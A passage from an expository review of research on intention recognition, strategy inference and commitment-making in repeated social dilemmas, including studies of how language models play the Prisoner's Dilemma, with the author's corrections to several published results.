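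The inference behind this simple rule is loose, although in many Bayesian problems a count is all an observer needs for a sound inference. For a memory of four, the "likelihoods" of the five possible counts for a cooperative player add up to 2.5 instead of 1. If cooperative players cooperated 95 per cent of the time and defective ones 5 per cent, three cooperative moves out of four would raise the probability that the co-player is cooperative from the prior of 45 per cent to more than 99 per cent. The recogniser also can't distinguish AllC from TFT, even though these are different decision rules and therefore different intentions. It would be more accurate to say that the method estimates how trustworthy the co-player has been.

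The recogniser's longer memory helps it tolerate mistakes, because one slip barely changes the count. But a partner with a good record can defect repeatedly before the recogniser responds. After ten rounds of mutual cooperation, a recogniser with a memory of ten and h = 0.6 will cooperate through seven defections in a row before responding, whereas TFT responds after one. Mistakes in the first few rounds are more harmful, because they create a bad impression that an optimistic recogniser takes longer to correct. Han therefore suggests starting with a low h and raising it during the match.

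### Learning rules from sample matches

Han's second recogniser does identify which rule a co-player is using. To train it, he had each of the four rules play against every possible sequence of opposing moves in matches of 5 to 10 rounds, 20 times over, with 5 per cent execution errors, which gave about 40,000 matches per rule. It uses the same formula as the recogniser for Linux users' activities, with codes such as RC in place of typed commands. Han then tested it on an equal number of new matches, in which the rules played opponents that moved at random.

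The program was right 82.4 per cent of the time overall: 99.9 per cent for AllD, 85.9 for AllC, 81.8 for TFT and 57.9 for WSLS. AllD is easy to recognise because it is the only one of the four that opens with a defection. The program's tie-breaking order probably explains part of the gap between TFT and WSLS. When several rules fit equally well, it chooses TFT over WSLS and WSLS over AllC, so its guess after an opening cooperation is always TFT. In a separate test with seven rules, Han let the program withhold weak guesses, and its precision rose above 90 per cent.

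A less obvious weakness is that the formula scores a code such as RC by its share of all the codes a rule produced in training. This share depends on how often situation R (mutual cooperation) came up, as well as on what the rule does in it. Against an opponent that moves at random, AllC reaches mutual cooperation nearly twice as often as TFT. The program therefore counts each cooperative move after mutual cooperation as evidence for AllC over TFT, even though TFT would have made the same move.

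This error has a useful side effect. Han's recogniser defects against anyone it takes for AllC, since AllC never retaliates. In a match without mistakes, it takes every cooperative partner for AllC after two rounds and defects in the third. AllC goes on cooperating and the recogniser goes on exploiting it. TFT and WSLS both retaliate in the fourth round, and the recogniser returns to cooperation in the fifth. The misplaced defection thus works as the probe that an observer needs to separate AllC from the other two. (Han writes that the fourth move also tells TFT and WSLS apart. That can't be right, since their moves are identical up to then and first differ in the fifth round, when WSLS cooperates and TFT defects.)

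### When do beliefs about a rule become correct?

Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, asked when an observer can rely on eventually being right about a co-player. Their agent starts with a list of types, each a complete program that turns the history so far into probabilities for the next move. The agent scores a type by multiplying the probabilities it gave to the observed moves, as in the five-round example above, so how often a situation arises doesn't distort the score. They extend a theorem by Kalai and Lehrer (1993) to prove that the agent's predictions eventually become as accurate as one likes, provided that the co-player keeps the same type throughout, that this type is on the list, and that the agent gave every type on the list a nonzero prior probability.

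The agent can predict a co-player's moves correctly without ever learning its type. In one of Albrecht and colleagues' examples, the co-player cooperates after each cooperation, but each time the agent defects, the co-player may switch to defecting permanently, with a chance of 0.1 for one type and 0.5 for the other. An agent that never defects will predict every move correctly and learn nothing about which type it faces. If it defects once and the co-player immediately switches to permanent defection, the odds are five to one in favour of the 0.5 type. Those odds then stay fixed, because both types behave identically from then on. Not knowing the type matters only if the agent is considering defecting.

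The guarantee fails if the co-player changes type. Suppose one type always makes move A, another always makes move B, and chance picks between them each round. Once the agent has seen both moves, each type has given zero probability to a move that was played, so both scores are zero. Adding the probabilities instead of multiplying them solves this case, because the scores then settle at the true proportions. But adding can give the wrong answer when different types can make the same move. If the co-player always plays A, and the list contains "always A" and "A or B at random", adding gives the correct type a probability of only two thirds, however long the match lasts. Albrecht and colleagues prove that adding works if, in the long run, the types don't randomise and no two choose the same move. The textbook rules don't meet this condition, since three of the four cooperate after mutual cooperation.

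In experiments with 78 simple two-player games, the agent had ten possible co-player types to choose from, including the correct one. It often identified the correct type after three to five rounds, and usually in fewer than 20. Its prior beliefs could still affect its long-run payoffs, because they influenced its first few moves and the co-player adapted to those moves, which changed the rest of the match.

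Knowing a co-player's design doesn't remove all uncertainty about what it will do. In *Predicting Plans and Actions in Two-Player Repeated Games*, Mathema, Goodrich and Crandall (2020) modelled S#, an algorithm that switches between several built-in strategies and can send messages about its plans. They gave the observer a model of S#'s internal states and the transitions between them, so that it could follow a switch rather than treat it as a contradiction. Even with this model, the observer predicted S#'s next move in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma correctly only about 89 per cent of the time. It identified whether S# was leading (punishing a partner that departed from its proposal) or following with 88 per cent accuracy.

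### Labelling the play of language models

Nobody can write down a language model's decision rule in this way, so Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, asked which of the four textbook rules its play most resembles. They trained several classifiers on simulated matches. With 5 per cent execution errors, the most accurate was an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence step by step and carries information forward, at about 94 per cent. Han's lower figure includes guesses made after only one or two moves, so the two aren't directly comparable. Huynh and colleagues then applied the LSTM to ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas between language models and kept only the matches in which it assigned each player one rule with a probability above 0.9.

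The labels for Mistral Large were 29.9 per cent TFT, 26.1 AllC, 24.3 WSLS and 19.7 AllD. Those for GPT-4o were 34.1 per cent WSLS, 26.4 AllC and 10.2 AllD, which leaves 29.3 for TFT. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 31.7 per cent AllC and 29.6 WSLS, with the rest split between TFT and AllD. Llama 3.1 405B had 46.5 per cent WSLS, which doesn't fit the same study's conclusion that Llama frequently defaults to AllD.

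The effects of language are just as uncertain. In the main analysis, AllD is most common with Arabic prompts, followed by Vietnamese. In the appendix, it is most common with English prompts, while Vietnamese prompts produce the most AllC. The appendix also reports that the model listed first in the prompt defected more than the second, and the percentages above are for the first player only. By default, the software that ran the games instructs each model to be either cooperative or selfish, so the labels may partly reflect those instructions. All four models date from 2024, and their successors may play differently.

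Even with better data, ten rounds are often too few to identify a strategy. If both players cooperate throughout, AllC, TFT and WSLS fit equally well and each should get a probability of about a third. If both defect throughout, AllD should get about 95 per cent, since TFT would have had to defect by mistake in the first round. If the classifier's probabilities were accurate, a filter at 0.9 would therefore discard the matches of constant cooperation and keep those of constant defection. However, Huynh and colleagues gave additional labels to matches that fitted more than one rule, which suggests that the classifier's probabilities were sometimes higher than the moves justified. These extra labels also mean that the percentages are shares of labels, not of matches.

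*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) uses the same four rules more cautiously. It first checks which rules match all ten moves, and records separately the cases where one rule fits, several fit or none fits. When there is no unique match, an LSTM picks the closest rule. The study treats the result as a resemblance and does not claim to identify the strategy the model is running. The method also provides a measure that needs no label, the number of moves that break the nearest rule.

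A language model may follow none of the four textbook rules. There are 32 rules that depend only on the previous round and never randomise, because each of the five situations can lead to either move. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) mentions a collection of about 240 strategies that researchers have built up since Robert Axelrod's tournament of 1980. Many of them depend on earlier rounds or use chance. None of the four textbook rules depends on the round number, so a model that cooperates until the final round and then defects would look like a cooperator that made a mistake.

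Researchers can avoid some of these problems by choosing the opponent. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), language models play against fixed strategies as well as against each other. Against a fixed strategy, every model faces the same opponent, so differences in play can't come from the opponent adapting. The fixed strategies also give reference points for comparing the models' behaviour, so researchers don't have to force each model into one of four classes. To distinguish AllC from TFT, a fixed strategy would have to defect occasionally.

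### Inferring what players want, and when it changes

Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026) used no list of strategies in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They analysed 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in public goods games, a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma for groups. In each round, every player decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the total and divides it equally, so contributing benefits the group but costs the contributor more than it returns.

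Inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards that would explain a player's behaviour. It resembles inverse planning, except that the model player learns by trial and error which choices are rewarded. Hausladen and colleagues first grouped players whose contributions followed a similar course, even if the rises and falls came in different rounds. They then fitted a model in which each player has one of several hidden reward functions, treated as intentions, and can switch between them from round to round. Going from one intention to two improved the fit most, and the two correspond roughly to cooperating and defecting.

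Some groups, including steady free riders and steady cooperators, kept one intention almost throughout. Others cooperated at first and then stopped for good. But 21.4 per cent of the players were "Switchers", who changed intention nearly every other round. They made up 41 per cent of players in games of 7 rounds, 34 per cent in games of 10, 10 per cent in games of 20 and none in games of 30. Hausladen and colleagues suggest that people try both cooperating and free riding early on, then settle down with experience. This is plausible, but different people played the long and short games, so the figures don't show that any individual settled down.

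It is also doubtful that the Switchers had intentions in Bratman's sense, because behaviour that lasts two rounds on average gives other people little to plan around. Hausladen and colleagues regard the switching as a distinct way of making decisions rather than noise, but a player who tossed a coin each round would also switch about half the time, and the Switchers responded only weakly to what others in their group contributed.

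The assumption that each player has a fixed type fails for these players. Hausladen and colleagues recommend patience, because a Switcher's defection is often followed by a return to cooperation, which retaliation could prevent. But a free rider's first defection looks the same. Telling the two apart takes several more rounds, and a patient partner earns less in each round in which the other player defects.

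## Does the ability to read intentions help cooperation evolve?

A patient recogniser can spread through a population only if it gains more from the cooperation it preserves than it loses to free riders. Han tested this in a population of 100 players of the repeated donation game, where each round was followed by another with probability 0.9. AllC and AllD were always available, and he added one conditional strategy at a time: TFT, WSLS or the trust-based recogniser, which weighs both players' recent moves, in this case those from the last two rounds.

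In the first of two settings, b was twice c, selection was weak (β = 0.1) and 1 per cent of moves were mistakes. In the second, b was three times c, selection was strong (β = 1) and 10 per cent of moves were mistakes. The table gives Han's published figures for the percentage of time the population spent in each strategy.

| Conditional strategy | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| TFT | 54 (AllD 40, AllC 6) | 10 (AllD 86, AllC 4) |
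| WSLS | 4 (AllD 95, AllC 1) | 0 (AllD 100, AllC 0) |
| Recogniser | 68 (AllD 25, AllC 7) | 91 (AllD 7, AllC 2) |

These figures overstate how well the recogniser does. Han's formula for the recogniser's payoffs leaves out round one, while the formulas for TFT and WSLS include it. The recogniser opens by cooperating, so round one is when it loses most to AllD. When nobody makes mistakes, for example, the recogniser and TFT make identical moves against AllD, yet with b = 2 the formulas give AllD 0.2 more per round against TFT. The formulas also leave out terms in the square of the error rate, which matter when mistakes are common. At 10 per cent errors they imply that two recognisers cooperate in 92 per cent of rounds, but the most possible is 90 per cent, because a tenth of all attempts to cooperate fail.

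When the calculation includes round one and every term, the recogniser's share is about 60 per cent in the first setting, where mistakes are rare. In the second, where they are common, its share is about 46 per cent and AllD's is 52, so the recogniser no longer keeps defectors out most of the time. TFT's 54 per cent in the first setting is correct, but its share in the second should be about 3 per cent instead of 10. The recogniser therefore still beats both rivals, narrowly in the first setting and by a wide margin in the second.

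The recogniser's advantage comes almost entirely from how it plays against other recognisers. Suppose two recognisers have been cooperating and one defects by accident. The other has now seen one cooperation and one defection, and has itself cooperated twice, so it keeps cooperating. With a 1 per cent error rate, two recognisers cooperate in 98.9 per cent of rounds, compared with 97.3 for two WSLS players and 91.5 for two TFT players. The recogniser cooperates with AllD in 11.2 per cent of rounds and TFT in 11.7, so the advantage over TFT that Han claims against AllD nearly disappears when the first round is counted. WSLS cooperates with AllD in 53 per cent of rounds, which is why it does so badly here.

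A longer memory helps further. In Han's simulations, recognisers that remembered six or ten rounds defected less often against each other and against AllC than those that remembered two, and cooperated less often with AllD. Optimism has a more mixed effect, because it makes a recogniser slower to respond both when its partner starts defecting and when its partner starts cooperating. After ten rounds of mutual cooperation, a recogniser with a memory of ten tolerates ten defections in a row if h = 0.9, but seven if h = 0.6. After ten rounds of mutual defection, its partner has to cooperate nine times before it responds if h = 0.9, but six times if h = 0.6.

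### Exploiting the unconditional cooperators

Han's other recogniser identifies which of the four textbook rules a co-player follows and then plays whatever did best against that rule in its training matches. It defects against AllD and AllC, cooperates with TFT, and cooperates with WSLS only after a round in which both players made the same move.

The intention recogniser exploits AllC players. *The Role of Intention Recognition in the Evolution of Cooperative Behavior*, by Han, Pereira and Santos, credits this with preventing the chance takeovers by AllC that open a TFT population to defectors. In a ten-round match without mistakes, with b = 2 and c = 1, two recognisers earn 9 each, while an AllC player that meets a recogniser earns −6. Two recognisers each lose 1 through misplaced defections in round three, so the recogniser needs more than four rounds to have an advantage over AllD, while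 TFT needs more than three.

In simulations with 3 per cent errors, each run started with equal numbers of AllC, AllD and one conditional strategy. The recogniser began to win some runs at a b/c of about 1.2 and won all of them from about 1.4. TFT began to win at 1.4 and won every run from 2.1, while WSLS never won at any ratio up to 2.4. Han then ran a mixed population with 80 AllD players and 40 each of AllC, TFT, WSLS, generous TFT and the recogniser. The recogniser took over the population, but when Han removed it, AllD took over instead.

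In a population that also included AllC, AllD, TFT and WSLS, with b three times c, the recogniser was the most common strategy at every strength of selection when 1 per cent of moves were mistakes. When 5 per cent were mistakes, WSLS beat it under strong selection.

### Inferring what the other player values

Both of Han's recognisers need a game with one move labelled "cooperate" and another labelled "defect". Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built an agent that doesn't. Their Bayesian Reciprocator infers how much other players care about each other's payoffs, and cares about a player to the extent that it believes this player is like itself. Its utility is

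$$U_i=R_i+\sum_{j\neq i}B_{ij}R_j$$

where R_i is its own payoff, R_j is player j's payoff, and B_ij is the probability it assigns to player j having the same utility function.

Suppose the Reciprocator can give up 1 unit of utility so that another player gains 3. Giving changes the Reciprocator's utility by 3B − 1, where B is the probability it assigns to the other player also being a Reciprocator, so it gives if B is above one third. B starts at one half, and the remaining probability is split equally among the other types, so the Reciprocator begins by giving. If the other player then withholds a gift without provocation, the only other types are selfish and altruistic players, and 2.5 per cent of actions are mistakes, B falls below 5 per cent and the Reciprocator stops giving.

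If the Reciprocator withheld first, the other player's withholding means something different, because another Reciprocator would also have retaliated. The Reciprocator therefore has to work out what the other player believes about it, which depends on what that player thinks the Reciprocator believes, and so on. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues stop this regress by assuming that players who have seen the same events share a single set of beliefs about them.

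The Reciprocator played games that never repeated exactly. Each decision involved two or three players, a varying number of options, and randomly drawn costs and benefits. In a population of ten that included selfish and altruistic players, the Reciprocator became the most common type when each pair interacted at least three times. With nine interactions per pair, it stayed ahead of selfish players as long as fewer than 30 per cent of actions were mistakes.

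It could also succeed when no two players met twice, if others could see enough of their actions. However, errors of perception hurt it much more than errors of action, because players who believe they have seen the same events may then hold different beliefs. With a perception error rate of 7.5 per cent, selfish players took over even when everyone observed everything.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also entered the Reciprocator in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against AllC, AllD, TFT, generous TFT, WSLS and others. It was the most common strategy for nearly all the match lengths, error rates and benefit-to-cost ratios they tried. Cooperation among the simpler strategies broke down once more than 10 per cent of actions were mistakes, while the Reciprocator could sustain it at two or three times that rate. The result held when it competed against every non-random strategy that depends only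 on the previous round.

The Reciprocator benefits throughout from the assumption that the types it considers are exactly those in the tournament. This meets one of the conditions under which Albrecht and colleagues could guarantee accurate predictions. A newcomer to a real population could not count on such an exact match.

### When the better-informed player loses

In all these simulations, each player's way of reading others stays fixed for a whole match. *Exploitation by asymmetry of information reference in coevolutionary learning in prisoner's dilemma* (Fujimoto and Kaneko, 2021) models two players who adjust their rules while playing each other. One could base its move on what both players did in the last round, and the other only on what its opponent did. The payoffs were T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

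Against an opponent with a fixed rule, the better-informed player eventually earned more. When both players learned, the outcome depended on the rules they started with. Some pairs ended in mutual cooperation and others in mutual defection. In all the rest, the less-informed player exploited the better-informed one.

The exploiter learns a grudging form of tit-for-tat, which always answers defection with defection but answers cooperation with cooperation only some of the time. Against this rule, a player that can take its own last move into account gains slightly by cooperating more readily after it has defected, because cooperation sometimes gets a cooperative reply. This generosity helps the exploiter far more than the generous player. The two players' rules then keep changing in response to each other, in a cycle like that of predator and prey numbers. At the centre of the cycle, the exploiter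 cooperates after a quarter of the other's cooperative moves and earns 2.5 per round, while the generous player earns 1, the same as if both always defected.

The losing player had a better view of its own past but never inferred the other player's rule, so the result is a warning about flexible learners more than about intention recognition. The result also holds only when T + S is larger than R + P. In the donation game both sums equal b − c, and Fujimoto and Kaneko found that without the inequality their players ended in either mutual cooperation or mutual defection. Han's results are therefore not affected.

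An earlier model is closer to intention recognition, because one player learns exactly how the other will respond to each of its possible actions. Fujimoto and Kaneko (2018), in *Functional Dynamics by Intention Recognition in Iterated Games*, prove that such a reader never loses by it if the other player simply makes its best reply. What happens to the other player depends on the game. In one of their examples, two players spend effort to win shares of a resource worth 1, and one gets more for each unit of effort. If its effort is 1.5 times as effective, the payoffs are:

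| Who reads the other | Stronger player | Weaker player |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Only the stronger | 0.375 | 0.063 |
| Only the weaker | 0.444 | 0.167 |

If the stronger player can read the weaker one's intentions, it sees that the weaker one will back down if pressed, so it spends more. A weaker player that can read the stronger one's intentions spends less, because it sees that the stronger one will then do the same, and both gain. In a second example, two firms choose how much to produce, and whichever firm reads the other gains at its rival's expense. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, reading intentions makes no difference, because the other player's best reply is to defect whatever the first player does. In the repeated game, a player can influence the other's next move, because that move can depend on the player's last one.

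### The price of recognition

Remembering past rounds and working out what they mean takes effort, and TFT does very little of either. Han reports that his results hold if the cost of recognition is "rather small" compared with c. In his first setting, with the payoffs corrected, it would have to be very small. If recognition costs 3 per cent of c in every round and TFT has no such cost, the recogniser's share falls from 60 per cent to about 54 and it no longer leads TFT. At 10 per cent of c, its share is about 41 per cent and AllD is the most common strategy.

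Part of the damage occurs because intention recognition is least useful when most players are already recognisers. AllC players then cooperate about as well without the cost of recognition, so they spread, and defectors then spread too. In the second setting, where mistakes are common and TFT does poorly, recognisers would still outperform TFT at a higher cost.

Shallower, less demanding reasoning might be enough. Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of a theory of mind*, modelled players who reason only a limited number of steps about each other in the Centipede Game, where two players take turns either ending the game or passing. They found that such players can evolve and do well, but one condition is that they sometimes make reasoning mistakes.

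### Strategies that aren't on the list

Han calls his second recogniser evolutionarily stable, meaning that no rare newcomer can invade a population of them, provided that matches last at least three rounds. He shows this only for a game in which the alternatives are AllC and AllD. With b = 2 and c = 1, a player that copies the recogniser but always defects in the last round of a ten-round match can invade, because it earns 10 against a recogniser, while two recognisers earn 9 each. Players can't use this particular strategy if they don't know which round is last, as in Han's tests of the trust-based recogniser.

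The second recogniser can still be tricked in other ways, because it treats an unfamiliar strategy as the closest one it knows. It cooperates with any player it takes for TFT, whatever happened in the last round, because TFT reliably retaliates and defecting against it is never worthwhile. An impostor could behave like TFT until the recogniser classifies it as TFT, then defect for as long as that classification lasts. Han points out that recognisers could add new strategies to their list as they meet them, but he leaves this to future work.

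An exploiter can take advantage of a Reciprocator by copying its behaviour only partially. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues write that nobody can fake the Reciprocator's behaviour without adopting it, which is true of a perfect copy, since an agent that acts like a Reciprocator in every situation is one for all practical purposes. Suppose again that the only types on the list are selfish players, altruists and Reciprocators, and that players repeatedly choose whether to pay 1 to give 3. Each refusal makes the selfish type more likely by the same factor that each gift makes it less likely. An exploiter that has given ten times can therefore refuse about ten times before the Reciprocator stops giving.

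The trust-based recogniser has the same weakness. Both agents assume that the other player's type never changes, so a long record of good behaviour can mislead them. The simulations include deceptive strategies, such as rules designed to extort a partner, but none that builds up a reputation and then exploits it. Until such strategies are included, the results show that recognisers can beat a particular set of rivals, but not that they would hold out in a population where new ways of looking cooperative keep appearing.

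### Does a longer memory help or hurt?

Han's recognisers cooperate better with a longer memory, but many language models cooperate less. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play each other for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds each copy could see, from none to 80. They tested seven open models from 2025 or earlier in four games. Cooperation fell as the visible history grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. For instance, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92 per cent of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma when it could see two rounds and 21 per cent when it could see 80.

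That is not typical of the Prisoner's Dilemma, though. Five of the seven models almost always cooperated in that game at every memory length from one round up, and Mistral-7B's cooperation rate fell only from 97 per cent with two rounds of memory to 85 per cent with 80. Most of the decline occurred in the other three games. Some memory also led to more cooperation than none. With no history, the models cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma between 3 and 82 per cent of the time.

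The content of the history mattered more than its length. In the Trust Game, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds visible but replaced all except the last two with invented rounds of mutual cooperation, which restored much of the lost cooperation. Reasoning often made the decline worse. In the game where reasoning made the most difference, Llama-3.3-70B with 80 rounds visible cooperated every time if it had to answer at once, but only 7 per cent of the time if it reasoned first.

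Liu and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B on samples of reasoning about future rounds. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points, depending on the game, even though all the samples came from one of the four games. They take this as evidence that a lack of forward-looking reasoning is part of the problem. But 98 per cent of the samples ended in a cooperative move, so the training may simply have taught the model to cooperate.

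The two findings are compatible because they concern different uses of memory. Han's recogniser adds up the moves it remembers, so one defection counts for less when it remembers more rounds. A language model need not weigh its history that way. It can treat one old defection as a reason to defect now, which adds another defection to the record that both players read in the next round. Liu and colleagues also measured how much the models cooperated, not which memory length would spread if agents copied whoever earned most.

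Han's recognisers could also get stuck in mutual defection. If two of them have defected against each other in every round they remember, they will keep defecting until a run of mistakes happens to look like goodwill. They seldom get stuck in his simulations, because every match starts with both trying to cooperate and lasts only about ten rounds. Liu and colleagues' matches could run fifty times as long, leaving far more time for mutual defection to start and persist.

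## When does it pay to propose a commitment?

An agent can deal with a stranger by proposing a commitment before the game, without the record of past behaviour that intention recognition needs. But the proposer gives up some of its payoff to arrange the deal, and other players can benefit from such deals without ever arranging one.

*Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) models commitment proposals in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The proposer pays the arrangement cost ε and cooperates if the other player accepts. If that player then defects, it must pay the proposer the compensation δ. If the other player refuses, the two don't play and earn nothing from the game. Two defectors also earn nothing in the donation game, so a robot that can't avoid sharing a power line gets the same result by defecting, which here means charging fast, after a refusal.

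The simplest version has four strategies: proposers, cooperators, defectors and fake committers. Cooperators never propose a deal, but they accept every one because they would cooperate anyway. Defectors refuse, while fake committers accept and then defect. When two proposers meet, only one pays, so each pays ε/2 on average. The table shows what the player on the left earns, using the payoffs from Han and colleagues (2012), written for the donation game.

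| | Proposer | Cooperator | Defector | Fake committer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Proposer** | b − c − ε/2 | b − c − ε | −ε | δ − c − ε |
| **Cooperator** | b − c | b − c | −c | −c |
| **Defector** | 0 | b | 0 | 0 |
| **Fake committer** | b − δ | b | 0 | 0 |

In this version, a proposer loses ε even when the other player refuses. In the 2013 version, the proposer loses ε only if the deal goes ahead, so the −ε in the table becomes 0.

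### How cheap and how strict a deal must be

The risk-dominance test compares what two strategies earn against an equal mix of both. Proposers have the advantage over defectors if

$$\left(b-c-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)-\varepsilon>0,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \varepsilon<\frac{2(b-c)}{3}$$

and over fake committers if

$$\left(b-c-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)+(\delta-c-\varepsilon)>b-\delta,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \delta>c+\frac{3\varepsilon}{4}$$

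For the charging robots, with b = 2 and c = 1, arranging a deal has to cost less than two thirds of a delivery. If arranging the deal costs half a delivery, the compensation has to exceed 1.375 deliveries.

Imitation can favour proposing a commitment even when the compensation is too small to make cheating unprofitable. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 1.4, a fake committer gains 0.6 from each proposer it cheats. Proposing is still favoured because two proposers earn 0.75 each from one another, while two fake committers earn nothing.

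Han and colleagues also consider fake committers who sometimes avoid paying compensation. Only the average compensation matters in the model, so if one fake committer in four pays, δ has to be four times as large, or more than 5.5 deliveries in this example. Once the average is high enough to keep fake committers out, raising it further makes little difference, and the arrangement cost matters most.

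### Players who let others pay

An acceptor keeps any deal that someone else proposes, but defects when nobody proposes one. It earns b − c from a proposer without paying anything towards the deal. Proposers have the advantage over acceptors if

$$\left(b-c-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)+(b-c-\varepsilon)>b-c$$

which again gives ε < 2(b − c)/3. This limit is the same whether or not refused proposals cost anything, because acceptors never refuse. If refusals are free, however, proposers have the advantage over defectors up to ε = 2(b − c). As deals become more expensive, acceptors therefore take over first.

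Plain cooperators always have a small advantage over proposers, whatever the size of ε, because they earn b − c from each other and from proposers without losing ε. Once cooperators have replaced the proposers, defectors, fake committers and acceptors can all exploit them, because no one proposes commitments any more. Proposers can then return, and the cycle starts again.

The next table gives the stationary distribution, as percentages of time, for 100 robots with δ = 4, β = 0.1 and no charge for refused proposals.

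| Arrangement cost | Proposers | Cooperators | Defectors | Fake committers | Acceptors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.05 | 81 | 3 | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| ε = 0.5 | 48 | 5 | 19 | 4 | 24 |
| ε = 1 | 16 | 3 | 24 | 5 | 52 |

Without commitments, defectors nearly always prevail. A low cost of arranging a deal, ε, almost reverses this outcome. Cooperators then make about nine in ten of the takeovers that end a period of universal proposing, even though their advantage is tiny. At ε = 1, acceptors are the most common strategy. They are willing to cooperate, but in a population of only acceptors nobody proposes, so everyone defects.

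As one remedy, the proposer can ask the other player to pay half of ε and, if it refuses, the proposer can call off the game. Han and colleagues find that this raises the limit on the arrangement cost from 2(b − c)/3 to 2(b − c). For the robots, the limit rises from two thirds of a delivery to two deliveries. Asking for a contribution also lowers the compensation needed, to c + ε/4 against a fake committer that pays its share. When ε is close to zero, proposers that pay all of it do slightly better, because the request puts some partners off.

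Han and colleagues compare proposing with costly punishment, in which a player gives up some of its own payoff to penalise defectors without any prior agreement. When ε is small, punishers need a penalty of about 14 to match the cooperation that proposers achieve with a far smaller one. When ε is large, punishment works better because it also penalises players that cooperate only when someone offers a deal. But punishers can also penalise cooperators, as experiments with people have shown. Under a commitment, only a player that accepted the terms can incur the penalty.

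### Paying before or after the answer

The calculations so far assume that a newcomer either takes over the population or dies out. In *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation*, Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2017) dropped this assumption and found that proposers and acceptors often settle into a stable mix. An acceptor does well as long as most of the players it meets are proposers. As acceptors become more common, they meet each other more often, and two acceptors earn nothing when they meet.

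In one version of the model, a proposer pays only after the other player has accepted, and two proposers share the cost. In the other, every proposer pays the full ε in advance. The equilibrium share of proposers in the mix is

$$x_{\text{after}}=1-\frac{\varepsilon/2}{b-c-\varepsilon/2},\qquad x_{\text{before}}=1-\frac{\varepsilon}{b-c}$$

With the robots' payoffs and ε = 0.25, about 86 per cent of agents are proposers if proposers pay afterwards, and 75 per cent if they pay in advance. Only meetings between two acceptors end in defection, and these make up about 2 per cent of all meetings when proposers pay afterwards and 6 per cent when they pay in advance.

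When Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues removed the acceptors, proposers that paid afterwards took over the whole population and kept defectors out on their own, while proposers that paid in advance lost to defectors.

The payoffs suggest why. A few proposers among defectors lose ε at every meeting if they pay in advance, and they rarely meet anyone who accepts. They gain only when more than ε/(b − c) of the players they meet accept, which is a quarter in this example. Without proposers, acceptors and defectors earn the same, so acceptors can exceed that share by chance, and proposers can then invade. These free riders therefore help cooperation start when proposers pay in advance, although they lower it when proposers pay afterwards.

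How much proposers need this help depends on how large a role chance plays in the model. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues used a population of 1,000. In a population of 100 with β = 0.1, a single proposer that pays in advance takes over a population of defectors with a probability of about 1.2 per cent, slightly above the 1 per cent for a neutral mutant. The proposer can therefore take over without the help of acceptors, though its advantage is small.

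Designers should therefore give agents an easy way to find out whether a partner is willing before they put resources into a deal. Two firms, for example, can ask each other whether they want a contract before either hires a lawyer, which saves legal fees when one of them would refuse. Screening out fake committers still requires a strong enough penalty or some evidence of what the partner intends. *Synergy between intention recognition and commitments in cooperation dilemmas* (Han, Santos and colleagues, 2015) combines the two.

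Timing matters much less in repeated games, because one payment covers the whole match. Proposers can usually keep defectors out without help, and Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues found that cooperation was generally higher without acceptors. They found no stable mixes of proposers and acceptors in these games.

### Mistakes and apologies

A different weakness of long agreements is that someone eventually defects by accident. In *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2015), players agree to cooperate in every round. The first to defect pays δ, and the agreement ends. With an execution error of α = 0.1, both players carry out their intention to cooperate in only 81 per cent of rounds. In matches that average ten rounds, the agreement lasts fewer than four on average.

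The players also needed a rule for whether to stop playing next, return to tit-for-tat or defect for the rest of the match. The most successful proposers usually defected, which the study calls revenge. The population still cooperated more than it did without commitments, because the prospect of agreements made proposing worthwhile.

The study then let a player that had defected apologise by paying its partner an amount γ, after which the agreement continued. An apology has to be expensive enough to put off players that defect on purpose. One that defects in every round saves c each time and pays γ each time, so γ has to be greater than c. Against acceptors that do this, the published condition is

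$$\gamma>c+\frac{3\varepsilon}{4}$$

This is the same condition as for δ, because a player that keeps defecting and apologising is a fake committer that pays after each defection instead of all at once. However, the formula counts the whole of ε in a single round. If the proposer pays ε once for a ten-round match, the second term shrinks to 3ε/40, and the requirement is only slightly stricter than γ > c.

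If apologies cost less than c, fake committers took over and cooperation fell below the level it had reached without any apologies. An apology that costs nothing, such as a line of text from a language model, made little difference to how proposers fared against defectors. With b = 2, c = 1 and δ = 4, cooperative proposers did best when γ was between 1 and 4, though they could tolerate a higher γ when mistakes were common. At α = 0.1, apologising did better than revenge until γ reached about 7.

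When players could set their own terms, those that demanded a larger apology than they offered did badly. Two such players can never satisfy each other, so the first mistake ends their agreement. The 2017 study, which allowed for mixed populations, found that acceptors are the main abusers of small apologies. They contribute nothing to setting up the agreement, then defect under it and give up little in apology.

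### Groups and institutions

Players in a group also have to decide how many must sign before an agreement takes effect. *Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives* (Flores and Han, 2024) simulated 10,000 players on a grid, each playing with its four neighbours in groups of five. A player first chose whether to commit, which cost nothing, and then whether to contribute to the common pot. It could base its contribution on whether enough of the group had committed.

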